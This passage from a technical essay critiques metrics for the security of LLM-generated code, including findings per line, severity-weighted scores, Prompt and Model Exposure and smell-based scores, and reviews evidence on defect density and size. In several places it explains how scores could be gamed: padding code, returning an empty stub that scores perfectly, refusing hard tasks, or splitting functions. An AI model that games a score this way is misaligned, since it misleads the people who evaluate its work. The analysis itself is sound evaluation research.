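Giving both models the same task weights fixes this. With equal weights, X scores 7.0 and Y scores 6.0. If task 1 counts three times as much as task 2, they score 8.5 and 7.5. Y gets the lower, and therefore better, score under any shared weights because it scores lower on each task. In some real comparisons, the ranking of models also changes when the researchers change the measure.

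Averaging has its own weakness because very short programs can dominate the result. *Security of LLM-generated Code* includes a seven-line program by IBM's watsonx that lets an attacker run operating-system commands. One finding in seven lines is a density of 14.3 per 100 lines. If the same model wrote a 700-line program with seven findings, its density would be 1.0, and the average of the two would be 7.6. The pooled ratio, 8 findings in 707 lines, would be 1.1. Neither figure describes a typical program by this model, so a study whose programs vary this much in length ought to show each program's result.

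For the same two tasks, X left 14 findings and Y left 30. A customer who asked for those two features would get over twice as many findings from Y, even though Y had the lower density on both. Y's density was lower on task 1 only because it used three times as many lines.

### Empty, refused and broken programs

If a model returns nothing, *S* is zero divided by zero. Kitchenham and colleagues require that a metric have no unexpected discontinuities. Meneely and colleagues illustrate this requirement with faults per line of code, which needs a special definition for zero lines. The choice of definition affects how models that refuse tasks are scored.

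Suppose a model would produce 2 findings in 100 lines on an easy task and 12 in 100 lines on a hard one. If it answers both, it scores 7.0 findings per 100 lines. If it refuses the hard one, the pooled ratio drops to 2.0, because a refusal adds no findings and no lines. Averaging the two tasks' scores, with the refusal counted as zero, gives 1.0. If the researchers save the model's apology as a file, a script that doesn't check for this may count it as several lines of code with no findings. *SecureForge* (2026), which tests ways to make models write safer code, strips explanations and other non-code text before running the analyser.

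Code that runs but doesn't do the job is harder to deal with. A model could answer the request for `find_orders` with this:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer, product):
    return []
```

This code never finds an order, but it scores a perfect zero under the rules of the earlier hand count because it has no injection flaw and no unused local variable.

One remedy is to leave out code that doesn't work. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) calculates its vulnerability rate only for programs that meet their functional requirements, so that incomplete output isn't counted as secure. *SecureForge* also reports vulnerability rates for code that passes generated tests. These rates are a useful measure of how likely working code is to be insecure.

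The vulnerability rate among working programs can still favour a weak model, because a weak model may succeed only at easy tasks that offer few chances for a security mistake. Suppose one model produces working code for 20 of 100 tasks, and 2 of those programs are vulnerable. Another produces working code for 80, of which 16 are vulnerable. The vulnerability rates are 10% and 20%, so the first model looks twice as safe. But the joint pass rate, which is the share of all 100 tasks that result in a working and secure program, is 18% for the first model and 64% for the second. This measure also counts refusals, empty files and useless stubs as failures without needing special rules.

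### Security checks that add lines

The standard way to repair the injection in `find_orders` is to send the values separately from the query. Suppose this shortens the function from nine lines to eight. The unused variable is now the only finding, so the score falls from 22.2 to 12.5. A programmer could instead keep the unsafe query and add six lines that reject any customer or product outside a fixed list. If the analyser recognises the check, the score falls to 6.7. The clumsier repair gets the better score, although the query would become dangerous again if someone removed the check.

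Adding two lines that reject an empty product name would lower the score from 22.2 to 18.2, even though they would do nothing to stop the attack.

The length of a check also varies. In the code that Mohsin and colleagues print, ChatGPT restricted a name field in C# with two one-line annotations, which make the field compulsory and limit it to 50 characters. Bard's whole-number check in C++ took six lines. Both are improvements of much the same kind, but Bard's adds three times as many lines to the denominator, partly because of the language, and so lowers the score more for the same number of findings.

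Secure programs often need more code, including long checks, and a raw count of findings doesn't adjust for this. *S* does, but it rewards extra lines regardless of what they do.

### When dividing by length makes sense

*LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of C and C++ code, gives the best reason for dividing by lines despite these defects. A model that writes less code may have fewer vulnerabilities "simply due to reduced output". For example, if a model stops halfway through a program, its low count is not evidence of skill. The OECD handbook similarly calls for scaling by a suitable measure of size, such as population or income, when a ranking includes both small and large countries.

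Dividing findings by lines of code is fair only if findings grow in proportion to length. Suppose that every web application a model writes has two findings in its set-up code, plus one for every further 100 lines. A program with 100 further lines has three findings, and one with 400 has six. Ignoring the few lines of set-up, the scores are 3.0 and 1.5 findings per 100 lines. The model added findings at the same rate after the set-up code in both programs, but the longer program scores half as much because its two set-up findings are spread over more lines. Researchers have studied whether findings in human-written software grow in proportion to length.

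Length must also reflect how much work the task required. That is plausible for two large systems written in the same language and formatted by the same tool, where one does ten times as much as the other. It is much less plausible for two answers to the same prompt. The shared task already makes those answers comparable, and any difference in length comes from the model's style, thoroughness or failure to finish.

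Finally, the programs need a similar mix of findings, and the tools must be about equally good at detecting them. Otherwise, dividing by code size makes the scores look comparable when they aren't. When all these conditions hold, *S* is a reasonable estimate of how often a reviewer will meet a finding while reading the code, but it is not a measure of risk.

### What other denominators would answer

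Models X and Y can illustrate the alternatives. Suppose that X's two programs contain 10 functions in total and Y's contain 25.

| Measure | X | Y | Lower figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled findings per 100 lines | 7.0 | 7.5 | X | How thickly do findings lie in all the code? |
| Average of the tasks' densities | 7.0 | 6.0 | Y | How thickly do they lie in the program for an average task? |
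| Findings per task | 7 | 15 | X | How many findings come with a requested feature? |
| Share of tasks with any finding | 100% | 100% | Tie | How often does a request produce flagged code? |
| Findings per function | 1.4 | 1.2 | Y | How many findings does an average function contain? |

Padding code with harmless lines doesn't change the number of findings per task. This measure suits comparisons in which every model gets the same prompts and finishes the work. Scores from different sets of tasks can't be meaningfully compared, because a "task" may be a ten-line function or a whole website.

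An even simpler score is the share of tasks with a finding. *SecureForge* treats any file that triggers the analyser as vulnerable and estimates the probability of a vulnerable file over repeated attempts. This removes most double counting, because five reports of one flaw still count as one vulnerable file. But differences in the score shrink as programs get longer. If each line independently has a 1% chance of a finding, about 95% of 300-line programs will have at least one. Halving that chance to 0.5% only lowers the share to 78%.

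Blank lines and comments don't affect a count of findings per function, and a function is closer to a unit of behaviour than a line is. But a model can halve its score by splitting every function in two. Y's advantage in the table might come entirely from writing smaller functions.

Some researchers invert the ratio or change its denominator. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* uses lines per CWE, which has no finite value for a program without findings, even though such programs should score best. The study found no CWE-mapped vulnerabilities in files by Amazon CodeWhisperer, so the ratio can't rank the tool with the cleanest record. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) divides the sum of severity weights by the number of vulnerabilities, which measures how serious the average vulnerability is, not how common vulnerabilities are. A program with one flaw of weight 9 and one of weight 1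 has an average of 5. Fixing the minor flaw makes the program safer but raises its average to 9, which is a worse score.

A regression can avoid fixing the role of length in advance. For instance, a researcher could fit

log(expected findings) = model effect + task effect + *b* × log(*L*)

If *b* is 1, findings grow in proportion to length, and the comparison works like one of findings per line. If *b* is 0, length does not matter, and the comparison works like one of findings per task. If *b* is 0.5, a program four times as long should have twice as many findings. The data determine *b*, whereas CSRM assumes it is 1.

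The value of *b* affects how X and Y compare. On task 1, Y wrote three times as many lines as X and had 2.7 times as many findings. Y did better than its length would predict only if *b* is above about 0.9. If *b* is 0.5, a model like X would have about 17 findings in a program of Y's length, and Y had 27. Estimating *b* well takes many programs per model and task, and Mohsin and colleagues had only one.

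Even with enough data, adjusting for length may remove something that the user cares about. Suppose that Y's program for task 1 was so long because it included an administration page that nobody had requested, with several injection flaws. The regression would predict more findings for a longer program, so those flaws would count only partly against Y. That is appropriate for asking whether Y writes cleaner code than X at a given length. But a customer who wants to know which model will leave fewer flaws in the shop's website needs the ones on the administration page to count in full.

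## Scores with severity weights, probabilities or a reference solution

The simplest way to make an injectable query cost more than an unused variable is to multiply each count by a weight before adding. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, do this with a weighted vulnerability density:

density = Σ (*wᵢ* × *vᵢ*) / LOC

Here *vᵢ* is the number of vulnerabilities of type *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight for that type. The formula has no term for code smells, so having fewer of them doesn't offset vulnerabilities.

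Navneet and Chandra don't explain how they chose the weights. For a separate severity score, a total that isn't divided by lines of code, they count a low-severity finding as 1, a medium one as 2 and a high one as 3. If the density uses the same scale and the injection in `find_orders` is rated high, the nine-line function scores 33 per 100 lines. Offsetting a new injection then takes three times as many clean lines as with a weight of 1, but padding the code still lowers the score, and duplicate reports and empty programs still distort it.

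The weights on a scale from 1 to 3 also differ fairly little. According to the paper, the number of findings falls with severity as a power law with an exponent of about 1.8. If the three levels have the values 1, 2 and 3, there are about 29 medium and 14 high findings for every 100 low ones. The low findings then make up 70% of the unweighted count and still half of the weighted total.

In the experiment, the researchers restarted generation whenever a model's output contained `eval`, `exec`, `pickle` or `subprocess`, which are Python features that often lead to serious flaws. The density therefore reflects this filter as well as the models, and a model that relied heavily on `eval` would score better than it should. The paper reports an average of 3.2 high-severity issues per 100 lines in code for databases and system administration, but it gives no density for any of its six models. Nobody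 checked the density against actual attacks on the code, so it can't yet be used for ranking.

### Prompt Exposure

*From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines Prompt Exposure (PE), a score for a request that a programmer might make. PE combines the severity of the flaw that the request tends to lead to, the chance that the model writes that flaw, and the likelihood that someone would word the request that way. It does not take lines of code into account.

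Severity comes from CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. A snippet can't have its own CVSS score, so the researchers gave each CWE type a representative score, using CVE records from January to September 2025. They raised 2 to the power of each record's score, averaged the results and took the base-2 logarithm. For example, two records with scores of 4 and 10 give (16 + 1,024) / 2 = 520, whose base-2 logarithm is about 9.0. Their ordinary average would be 7, so this method gives severe records much more influence.

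The resulting scores run from 6.4 for cross-site scripting to 8.8 for unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. SQL injection gets 7.5.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, the team had the model write 25 programs for each prompt and for each of ten ChatGPT rewordings of it. *P* is the share of syntactically valid programs in which the static analyser CodeQL finds the flaw that the prompt targets.

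*R* stands for the likelihood that someone would use a particular wording. The researchers calculate it from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 gives an *R* of 0.73, 20 gives 0.5 and 40 gives 0.12. This is a rough substitute for data on what programmers type, since an odd file name can raise the perplexity of a common request.

The formula for a prompt is

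PE = max(0, log₂(average over wordings of 2^CVSS × *P* × *R*))

In the experiment, all wordings of a prompt have the same severity, so this simplifies to

PE = CVSS + log₂(average of *P* × *R*)

with negative results set to zero. Each halving of the average chance takes one point off the score. A flaw of severity 8 therefore scores the same as a flaw of severity 7 that appears twice as often.

A prompt's wording can greatly affect whether the code is vulnerable. When the researchers asked CodeLlama 34B to create a small web application "with a single route" that greets a visitor by name, all 25 programs were vulnerable to cross-site scripting. When they asked for one "featuring a solitary route", none were, because the model happened to use a library function that neutralises hostile text automatically. If these were the only two wordings and both had an *R* of 0.5, the average of *P* × *R*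 would be 0.25, and PE would be 6.4 − 2 = 4.4. The published score, which covers all eleven wordings, is 4.9.

### Model Exposure

Model Exposure (ME) combines a model's prompt scores in the same way:

ME = log₂(average over prompts of 2^PE)

Vallez and colleagues calculated this composite score for seven open-weight models on 17 Python prompts from Asleep at the Keyboard, a 2021 benchmark of situations where insecure code is likely. CodeLlama 70B scored 7.0, 5.4, 4.7, 4.2, 4.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 on ten of the prompts and zero on the other seven. Raising 2 to the power of each score and adding the results gives about 258 (each zero contributes 1). Dividing by 17 gives 15.2, and the base-2 logarithm of that is the model's composite score, 3.9.

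Half of that 258 comes from the prompt that scored 7.0. It tests for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. If CodeLlama 70B always answered that prompt safely, its ME would fall from 3.9 to 3.0. But all seven models scored 6.9 or 7.0 on it, so the prompt with the largest effect on ME barely distinguishes the models.

| Model (instruction-tuned version) | Vulnerable share of valid code | ME |
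|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 32% | 3.9 |
| StarChat 2 | 14% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 18% | 4.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 15% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 18% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 27% | 4.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 24% | 4.9 |

CodeLlama 70B has the highest share of vulnerable code but the best ME. The authors attribute this to the low severity of its flaws, many of which are cross-site scripting, the mildest type in the test.

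Severity can't be the whole explanation, though. Subtracting it from the prompt scores leaves an average *P* × *R* of about 8% for CodeLlama 70B, about the same as for Qwen2.5 Coder (8%) and DeepSeek Coder (9%), even though CodeLlama 70B has a much higher share of vulnerable code. So most of its disadvantage disappears before severity is counted.

Broken code may explain the reversal. The share in the table pools all valid programs, so a wording that produced few valid programs counts for little. PE includes every wording in the average, and sets *P* to zero if none of the wording's programs are valid. A model that often returned broken code for prompts it would otherwise have answered safely could therefore have a high pooled share and a moderate PE. Alternatively, CodeLlama 70B's flaws may have been concentrated in wordings with a low *R*. In either case, the reversal doesn't prove that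 the model's flaws are mild.

CodeLlama 70B's lead over StarChat 2 is also tiny. Recalculating the MEs from the published prompt scores gives 3.93 for CodeLlama 70B and 3.96 for StarChat 2. The paper's appendix has a second set of prompt scores, for which the researchers averaged the CVE records with base 10 instead of base 2. Combined in the same way, those scores give 4.94 for CodeLlama 70B and 4.89 for StarChat 2, which reverses the order. Both gaps are within the rounding error of the published figures, so it is sensible to treat the two models as tied.

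ME still avoids some faults of a density, since extra lines don't change it and a frequent mild flaw doesn't automatically outweigh a rarer severe one. But the researchers didn't try to exploit the programs or compare the scores with real incidents. They also note that CodeQL looks for specific patterns, so it may miss insecure code generated from a reworded prompt.

### How much the weights decide

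A CVSS score rates a specific vulnerability in a specific product. Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that CVEs of the same CWE type can have drastically different scores, and that published records are skewed towards severe vulnerabilities. Their method gives an injectable query 7.5 whether it takes input from a public search box or runs in a nightly script with fixed inputs.

Even if the severities were right, someone would have to decide how much worse an 8 is than a 7. Adding CVSS scores counts it as one seventh worse. The exponential method with base 2 counts it as twice as bad, because it assumes that each point doubles the expected damage. According to the paper, such assumptions are common in actuarial work on cybersecurity, but security practitioners often object that CVSS is meant to communicate how urgent a repair is.

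The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models complete the same 100 tasks. Model D leaves ten cross-site scripting flaws (severity 6.4 each), and model E leaves six unsafe deserialisations (severity 8.8 each).

| Weighting | Model D | Model E | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw counts as 1 | 10 | 6 | D |
| Sum of CVSS scores | 64 | 53 | D |
| Sum of 2^CVSS | 844 | 2,674 | E |

The last two rows use the same flaws and severities. Model E is worse if each extra severity point multiplies the damage by more than about 1.24. Few people could say with confidence whether the true multiplier is 1.1 or 2, and it probably differs between a bank and a hobby website.

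Kahn and Hastings (2026) use a plain sum in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three office automation scripts each, and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review the scripts for vulnerabilities. They merged duplicate findings and added up the CVSS scores for each model. The totals differed by less than 10%, and Kahn and Hastings conclude that no model was safer than the others.

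The review prompt made that result likely by allowing at most five findings per script. The nine scripts produced 45 findings, so every script reached the limit. A script with twenty flaws would have had the same number of findings at that stage as a script with five. The models could then differ only in how severe the findings were and how many were duplicates.

The plain sum also gives severe flaws too little weight. The worst finding, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make the program send requests to addresses inside a company's network. It scored 9.3 and dead code scored 4.8, so two pieces of dead code add more to the total. Kahn and Hastings say that treating these two kinds of finding as equal is unrealistic. They also treat the scores as only a starting point, for much the same reasons that the National Vulnerability Database gives. They didn't exploit any of the flaws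 but suggest doing so in a laboratory next.

### The Propensity Smelly Score

A count depends on which programs a model happens to write. The Propensity Smelly Score (PSC) tries to get around this by using the model's own probabilities. A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives every possible next token a probability. Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, collected Python functions from GitHub in which the analyser Pylint had found a smell. They fed each function to a model and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the smelly passage:

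PSC = average of P(token | all earlier tokens), over the tokens of the smell

The score for a type of smell is the average over many functions, and the researchers call a model prone to a smell if the score is at least 0.5. CodeLlama 7B and Mistral 7B were both prone to 10 of 13 types. They scored 0.80 and 0.77 for `except` clauses that catch almost any error, and 0.40 and 0.36 for functions with too many arguments.

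The authors interpret 0.5 as meaning that the smell is more likely than a coin flip, but an average of token probabilities is not the probability of the whole passage. Suppose that a model is about to handle an error, and gives these probabilities:

| Code | `except` | Error type | `:` | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `except Exception:` (smelly) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
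| `except ValueError:` (clean) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The smelly version has a PSC of 0.73, well above the threshold, but the model would write it only about a quarter of the time and would write the clean version more often. The easily predicted tokens on either side raise the average, and PSC doesn't account for the clean alternative. A model that is good at predicting code in general could therefore score badly on this measure without being more likely to write smelly code than clean code.

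The score also describes how a model continues human-written code that contains code smells, and the model may write differently when it starts from a request. Velasco and colleagues say another study would have to determine whether PSC correlates with the overall quality of generated code.

Their follow-up, *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about other questions. They made small changes to programs that don't affect their behaviour, such as turning `a == b` into `b == a`, and report that the score was stable for 31 of 41 smell types. It was less stable for smells that depend on names and formatting. To compare models of different sizes and designs, they again gave every model the same human-written snippets, so those comparisons include no model-written code. In a separate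 test of methods for choosing the next token, CodeLlama wrote the second half of each function.

The follow-up also compares PSC with a "severity" label, which rates a snippet as highly severe if more than half of its tokens belong to a smell. A harmless style problem that runs through a whole function would therefore count as highly severe, while a single hard-coded password in a long function would not. In the user study, 18 programmers saw the scores and 18 didn't, and both groups judged how important each smell was to fix and how confident they felt. This can show whether PSC helps people interpret a model's behaviour, but neither paper tests whether attackers break into code more often when it comes from a model with a higher PSC.

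### The smell increase rate

A count of 30 smells per program is hard to interpret without knowing how many a competent person would leave. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, compare each model's programs with human reference solutions to the same tasks:

increase rate = (model's smells per program − reference smells per program) / reference smells per program

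The study used 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The reference solutions came from the textbook authors or from highly rated forum answers. Four models from 2021 to 2023 each wrote one program per task, and three static analysers searched all the code for smells. The reference solutions averaged 19.378 smells each and Codex's programs averaged 35.844, an increase of 16.466 / 19.378, or 85%.

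The last column below leaves out smells of layout and placement, nearly all of which are indentation errors.

| Model | Smells per program | Increase rate | Programs passing all tests | Increase rate without layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.6 | 42% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 31.4 | 62% | 74% | 44% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 31.8 | 64% | about 68% | 37% |
| Codex | 35.8 | 85% | about 68% | 42% |

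(The paper's abstract gives 65.05% for ChatGPT, but its results table has 64.05%, which fits the counts.)

Every model is compared with the same reference solutions, so dividing by the number of smells in them gives the same ranking as plain smells per program. The reference adds a sense of scale and allows a fairer comparison between topics. For example, programs about inheritance, which builds one class of object from another, have many smells whether a person or a model writes them.

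The ranking still depends on which smells count. Indentation alone accounts for about 78% of the average increase, and an automatic formatter could fix it in seconds. Giving layout smells a weight of zero is easy to defend in a security score, and it changes the rank of three of the four models. Gemini Pro drops from second place to last, and Codex moves from last to third. Falcon's code becomes almost as clean as the human code.

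Falcon also seems to owe much of its lead to programs that don't work. It passed the fewest tests, and its incorrect programs had 23.7 smells on average, compared with 32.1 for its correct ones. Among correct programs only, Falcon ranks third, behind Gemini Pro (30.6) and ChatGPT (31.3) and ahead of Codex (35.6). This comparison is loose because each model solved a different set of tasks.

Percentage increases also become unstable when the reference solutions have few smells. Faulty names rose from 4 in the 1,000 reference programs to 50 in ChatGPT's, an increase of 1,150%, although 50 is still only one for every twenty programs. The increase is undefined for abstraction smells because the reference solutions had none.

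Paul and colleagues designed the measure for qualities such as readability and ease of maintenance, and didn't test it against security flaws or attacks. Using it for security would require reference solutions that someone had checked for vulnerabilities. A popular forum answer can contain a query vulnerable to injection, and a model that reproduced the answer exactly would have an increase rate of zero.

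## Evidence from human-written software on size, alerts and smells

Researchers were dividing defects by lines of code decades before CSRM, so there is plenty of data on whether this is a good idea. Most of the data concern defects (or faults) in general, meaning errors that programmers later had to fix, and only some of those are security flaws. The usual unit is a module, such as a file, a routine or a class (which bundles data with the functions that use it).

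### Small modules look worse

In 1984, Basili and Perricone compared modules in a Fortran project at the Software Engineering Laboratory and were surprised to find more errors per line in the smaller ones. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) reproduces their figures. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes each module's size is the midpoint of its size band.

| Module size, up to | Modules | Errors per 1,000 lines | Errors per module |
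|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lines | 258 | 16.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 lines | 70 | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| 150 lines | 26 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 200 lines | 13 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 225 lines | 3 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

The longer modules had more errors, but not in proportion to their length. Between the first band and the fourth, length grew sevenfold and errors a little over threefold.

Other researchers found that defect density fell as modules grew and then rose again, and concluded that modules have an ideal size, an idea known as the Goldilocks Conjecture. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists proposed ideals that include 25 to 80 executable lines, 83 statements in Ada and 877 lines in Jovial. If the conjecture were right, the standard advice to break programs into small pieces would be harmful. El-Emam and colleagues argue that the evidence for the conjecture is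 an arithmetic artifact.

### A correlation made by division

If every module has two defects, whatever its length, then modules of 50, 100 and 200 lines have 4, 2 and 1 defects per 100 lines. Density falls as length rises only because length is in the denominator.

The same thing happens when defects vary at random. El-Emam and colleagues give a formula by Chayes for the correlation between a ratio and its own denominator when the two raw quantities are unrelated. Write *v* for the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean. For defects *D* and lines *L*, the formula becomes

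correlation of *D*/*L* with *L* ≈ −*v*(*L*) / √(*v*(*D*)² + *v*(*L*)²)

If defects and length are unrelated but vary equally relative to their means, the correlation between defect density and length is about −0.71. A plot of density against length would therefore show a strong downward trend.

El-Emam and colleagues use smoking figures to show how misleading this can be. Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of packs smoked per day. But deaths divided by packs per day are highest among the lightest smokers and lowest at about three quarters of a pack, which would make that the ideal amount to smoke.

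They also describe a 1997 simulation in which Rosenberg found a negative correlation between density and size regardless of how size and faults were distributed. That claim is too strong, because density would rise with length if defects grew with the square of length. If defects grew in exact proportion to length, density would be flat, and El-Emam and colleagues cite work on whole programs by Takahashi and Kamayachi to make that point. Malaiya also objects that Rosenberg's argument assumes defects are independent of size.

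The arithmetic undermines the claim that small modules are badly written, but it doesn't show that defects grow in proportion to length, which is the assumption behind a findings-per-line score. To test that assumption, researchers have to measure directly how the number of defects changes with size.

### Estimating the exponent

A convenient way to describe the relationship is a power law, in which *b* plays the same role as in the earlier regression:

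*D* = *aL*<sup>*b*</sup>

The density is then *aL*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, and doubling the length multiplies it by 2<sup>*b*−1</sup>. If *b* is 0.8, that factor is 0.87. With no change in programming quality, a program twice as long then has a density about 13% lower, and one ten times as long has a density about 37% lower.

In *Theory of relative defect proneness*, Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008) estimated *b* for ten programs in KOffice, an open-source office suite. They followed 5,203 C++ classes from April 1998 to January 2006 and identified 10,367 defect fixes by searching the developers' notes for words such as "bug" and "fix". They used a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival, to estimate how a class's size affected its chance of receiving a fix at any given time. The model allows for classes that grow, shrink or disappear.

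The exponents ranged from 0.41 for Krita, a painting program, to 0.84 for Kexi, a database tool. Doubling the length of a class would therefore lower its defect density by 33% in Krita and by 10% in Kexi. Nine of the ten exponents were significantly below 1, and the tenth, Kexi's, was below 1 with 85% confidence. Koru and colleagues conclude that, if this pattern holds generally, comparing modules by defect density "will always penalize smaller modules".

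They also found that in a commercial IBM database system, inspecting the smallest classes first would have covered over four times as many defects as inspecting the largest first, if inspectors had time to read only 40,000 of its roughly 186,000 lines. In *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship*, Koru, Zhang and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in Mozilla, Cn3d, JBoss and Eclipse, where defects grew roughly with the logarithm of class size.

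Basili and Perricone's most plausible explanation was that mistakes in the connections between modules are spread evenly over large and small modules. Each module would then start with the same expected number of defects, much as each web application in the earlier example had two findings in its set-up code. Malaiya's model combines a fixed number of defects per module with a defect density within the code that rises with module size. This produces a U-shaped density curve without relying on a statistical illusion, so the Goldilocks researchers may have been partly right, though for the wrong reasons.

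### Very short files

In *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, Syer, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) reproduced the KOffice result from the original data. But when they studied four larger projects, they found that no single exponent fitted all the files in a project, so they divided the files by size and estimated an exponent for each group.

Because a fix may come years after the mistake, they also traced each repaired line back to the revision that had last changed it and treated that revision as the source of the defect. They measured time in revisions instead of minutes.

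| Project | Smallest group of files | Exponent | Exponent, middle group | Exponent, largest files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | up to 116 lines | 1.66 | 0.37 | −1.33 |
| Eclipse | up to 70 lines | 1.62 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Firefox | up to 89 lines | 1.82 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| NetBeans | up to 35 lines | 1.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Among the smallest files, doubling a file's length raises its defect density by 54% to 77%. Density peaks in medium-sized files and then falls, which is the opposite of the "Goldilocks" hypothesis that medium-sized files have the lowest defect density.

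Syer and colleagues say that the exponents for small files are all reliably above 1. That is true of three projects, but the standard error for NetBeans gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.1, which is too wide to show whether its exponent is above 1.

The low exponents for large files also need care when applied to newly generated programs, where every line is new. The exponents describe the chance that a single revision introduces a defect. A revision to a 5,000-line file may change only ten lines, and there is little reason for that chance to rise with the number of unchanged lines.

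Many programs in tests of language models are as short as the smallest files in this study. If the exponents for those files apply, CSRM is biased against long programs, while the KOffice exponents imply a bias in their favour. Either way, the assumption of strict proportion is inaccurate, and a researcher who doesn't know which exponent applies can't correct the score for length afterwards.

However, El-Emam and colleagues mention a reanalysis by Card and Glass and a study of an Ericsson system by Fenton and Ohlsson, neither of which found a clear relationship between size and defect density. A findings-per-line score depends on density staying flat as size grows. That seems a reasonable first guess for large systems made of many similar modules, since doubling the number of modules should roughly double the defects.

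### Alert density and later vulnerabilities

Even a perfect adjustment for length is of little use unless static analyser alerts are related to real vulnerabilities. Researchers used alerts as a proxy for vulnerabilities well before CSRM. In 2012, for example, Walden and Doyle proposed the Static-Analysis Vulnerability Indicator (SAVI), which combines several kinds of static analysis data to rank applications by how vulnerable they are likely to be.

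The natural test is to scan a set of applications, wait, and see whether those with more alerts per line have more vulnerabilities reported per line. Unfortunately, this test can succeed by arithmetic alone. Take three invented programs:

| Lines | Alerts | Vulnerabilities reported later | Alerts per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
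| 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The programs all have the same number of alerts and the same number of vulnerabilities, but their two densities are perfectly correlated because both counts are divided by length. If alerts, vulnerabilities and lines varied independently and by the same proportion of their means, the approximation behind Chayes's formula would give a correlation of about 0.5 between the densities. A reported correlation of 0.5 may therefore come only from the shared denominator. It would be more convincing to predict the number of vulnerabilities from the number of alerts, with length as a separate variable.

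Reported vulnerabilities are also an imperfect standard. More people look for flaws in a popular application, so it may have more reports than an obscure one with worse code. An application can also gain reports because its developers have become more diligent about publishing them.

A finding about defects in general gives another reason for caution. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes two releases of a major system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. One likely reason is that thorough testing both finds faults and leads to their repair, so the number of faults found before release partly measures the testers' effort.

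The same could happen with alerts. If a team routinely fixes what its analyser reports, its alert history is weak evidence about the released code, and the alerts left in the current version are mostly ones the team chose to ignore. This is less of a problem for generated code because researchers usually scan it before anybody has repaired it, so the alerts at least describe the code in its present state.

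### Smells after allowing for size

Long programs tend to have more smells, more complicated structure and more defects. A study that ignores length can therefore find that smells predict defects when both simply increase with length.

*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999), an early version of a 2001 journal article, shows how strong this effect can be. In its invented example, 91 of 110 classes with many links to other classes are faulty, compared with 19 of 110 classes with few links, so the odds of a fault are about 23 times higher in the first group. This difference arises only because most of the heavily linked classes are large. It disappears when large and small classes are analysed separately, since about 91% of the large classes and about 9% of the small ones are faulty, regardless of their links.

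They then tested real code, a C++ telecommunications framework written by 14 programmers. Users had reported 192 faults, which affected 70 of the framework's 174 classes. The table shows how a class's odds of being faulty change when each structural measure rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means no change.

| Measure of a class | Ignoring size | Allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Total complexity of its functions | 1.74 | 0.80 |
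| Number of other classes it is linked to | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Number of functions it can set off | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Number of functions it adds to its parent class | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Lack of common purpose among its functions | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Once the researchers included lines of code in the analysis, none of the five measures had a statistically significant effect. Lines of code did have a significant effect, and each standard deviation increase made the odds of a fault 1.9 to 2.8 times as high.

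Many smells are extreme values of these measures, though the measures themselves are not smells. For instance, a class that does too much has many functions, and a tangled class has many links. Complexity and length were so closely correlated (0.88) that 174 classes may be too few to separate their effects, so the study could have missed a modest effect of complexity.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objects to controlling for size. He argues that size is not a confounder because it does not come causally before the other measures. The objection is a good one for some smells. Copying a block of code makes a program longer, so a researcher who holds length constant may remove part of the harm of copying from the estimate.

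Evanco's point matters more for explaining why code is faulty than for a score that only has to rank programs. If a smell count adds no information once the length is known, it won't improve the ranking, whatever the causal relationship. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that size distorted the apparent effect of most such measures. Both that study and the 2001 article recommended always controlling for size when testing the measures one at a time.

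Research on security gives more support to smells as indicators. Shin and Williams, and later Chowdhury and a colleague, found that measures of complexity and of the links within and between classes could be early signs of vulnerabilities. In 50 open-source projects, Siavvas and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between technical debt per line and security alerts per line. Technical debt is an estimate of the work needed to repair shortcuts and poor structure, and much of it consists of smells.

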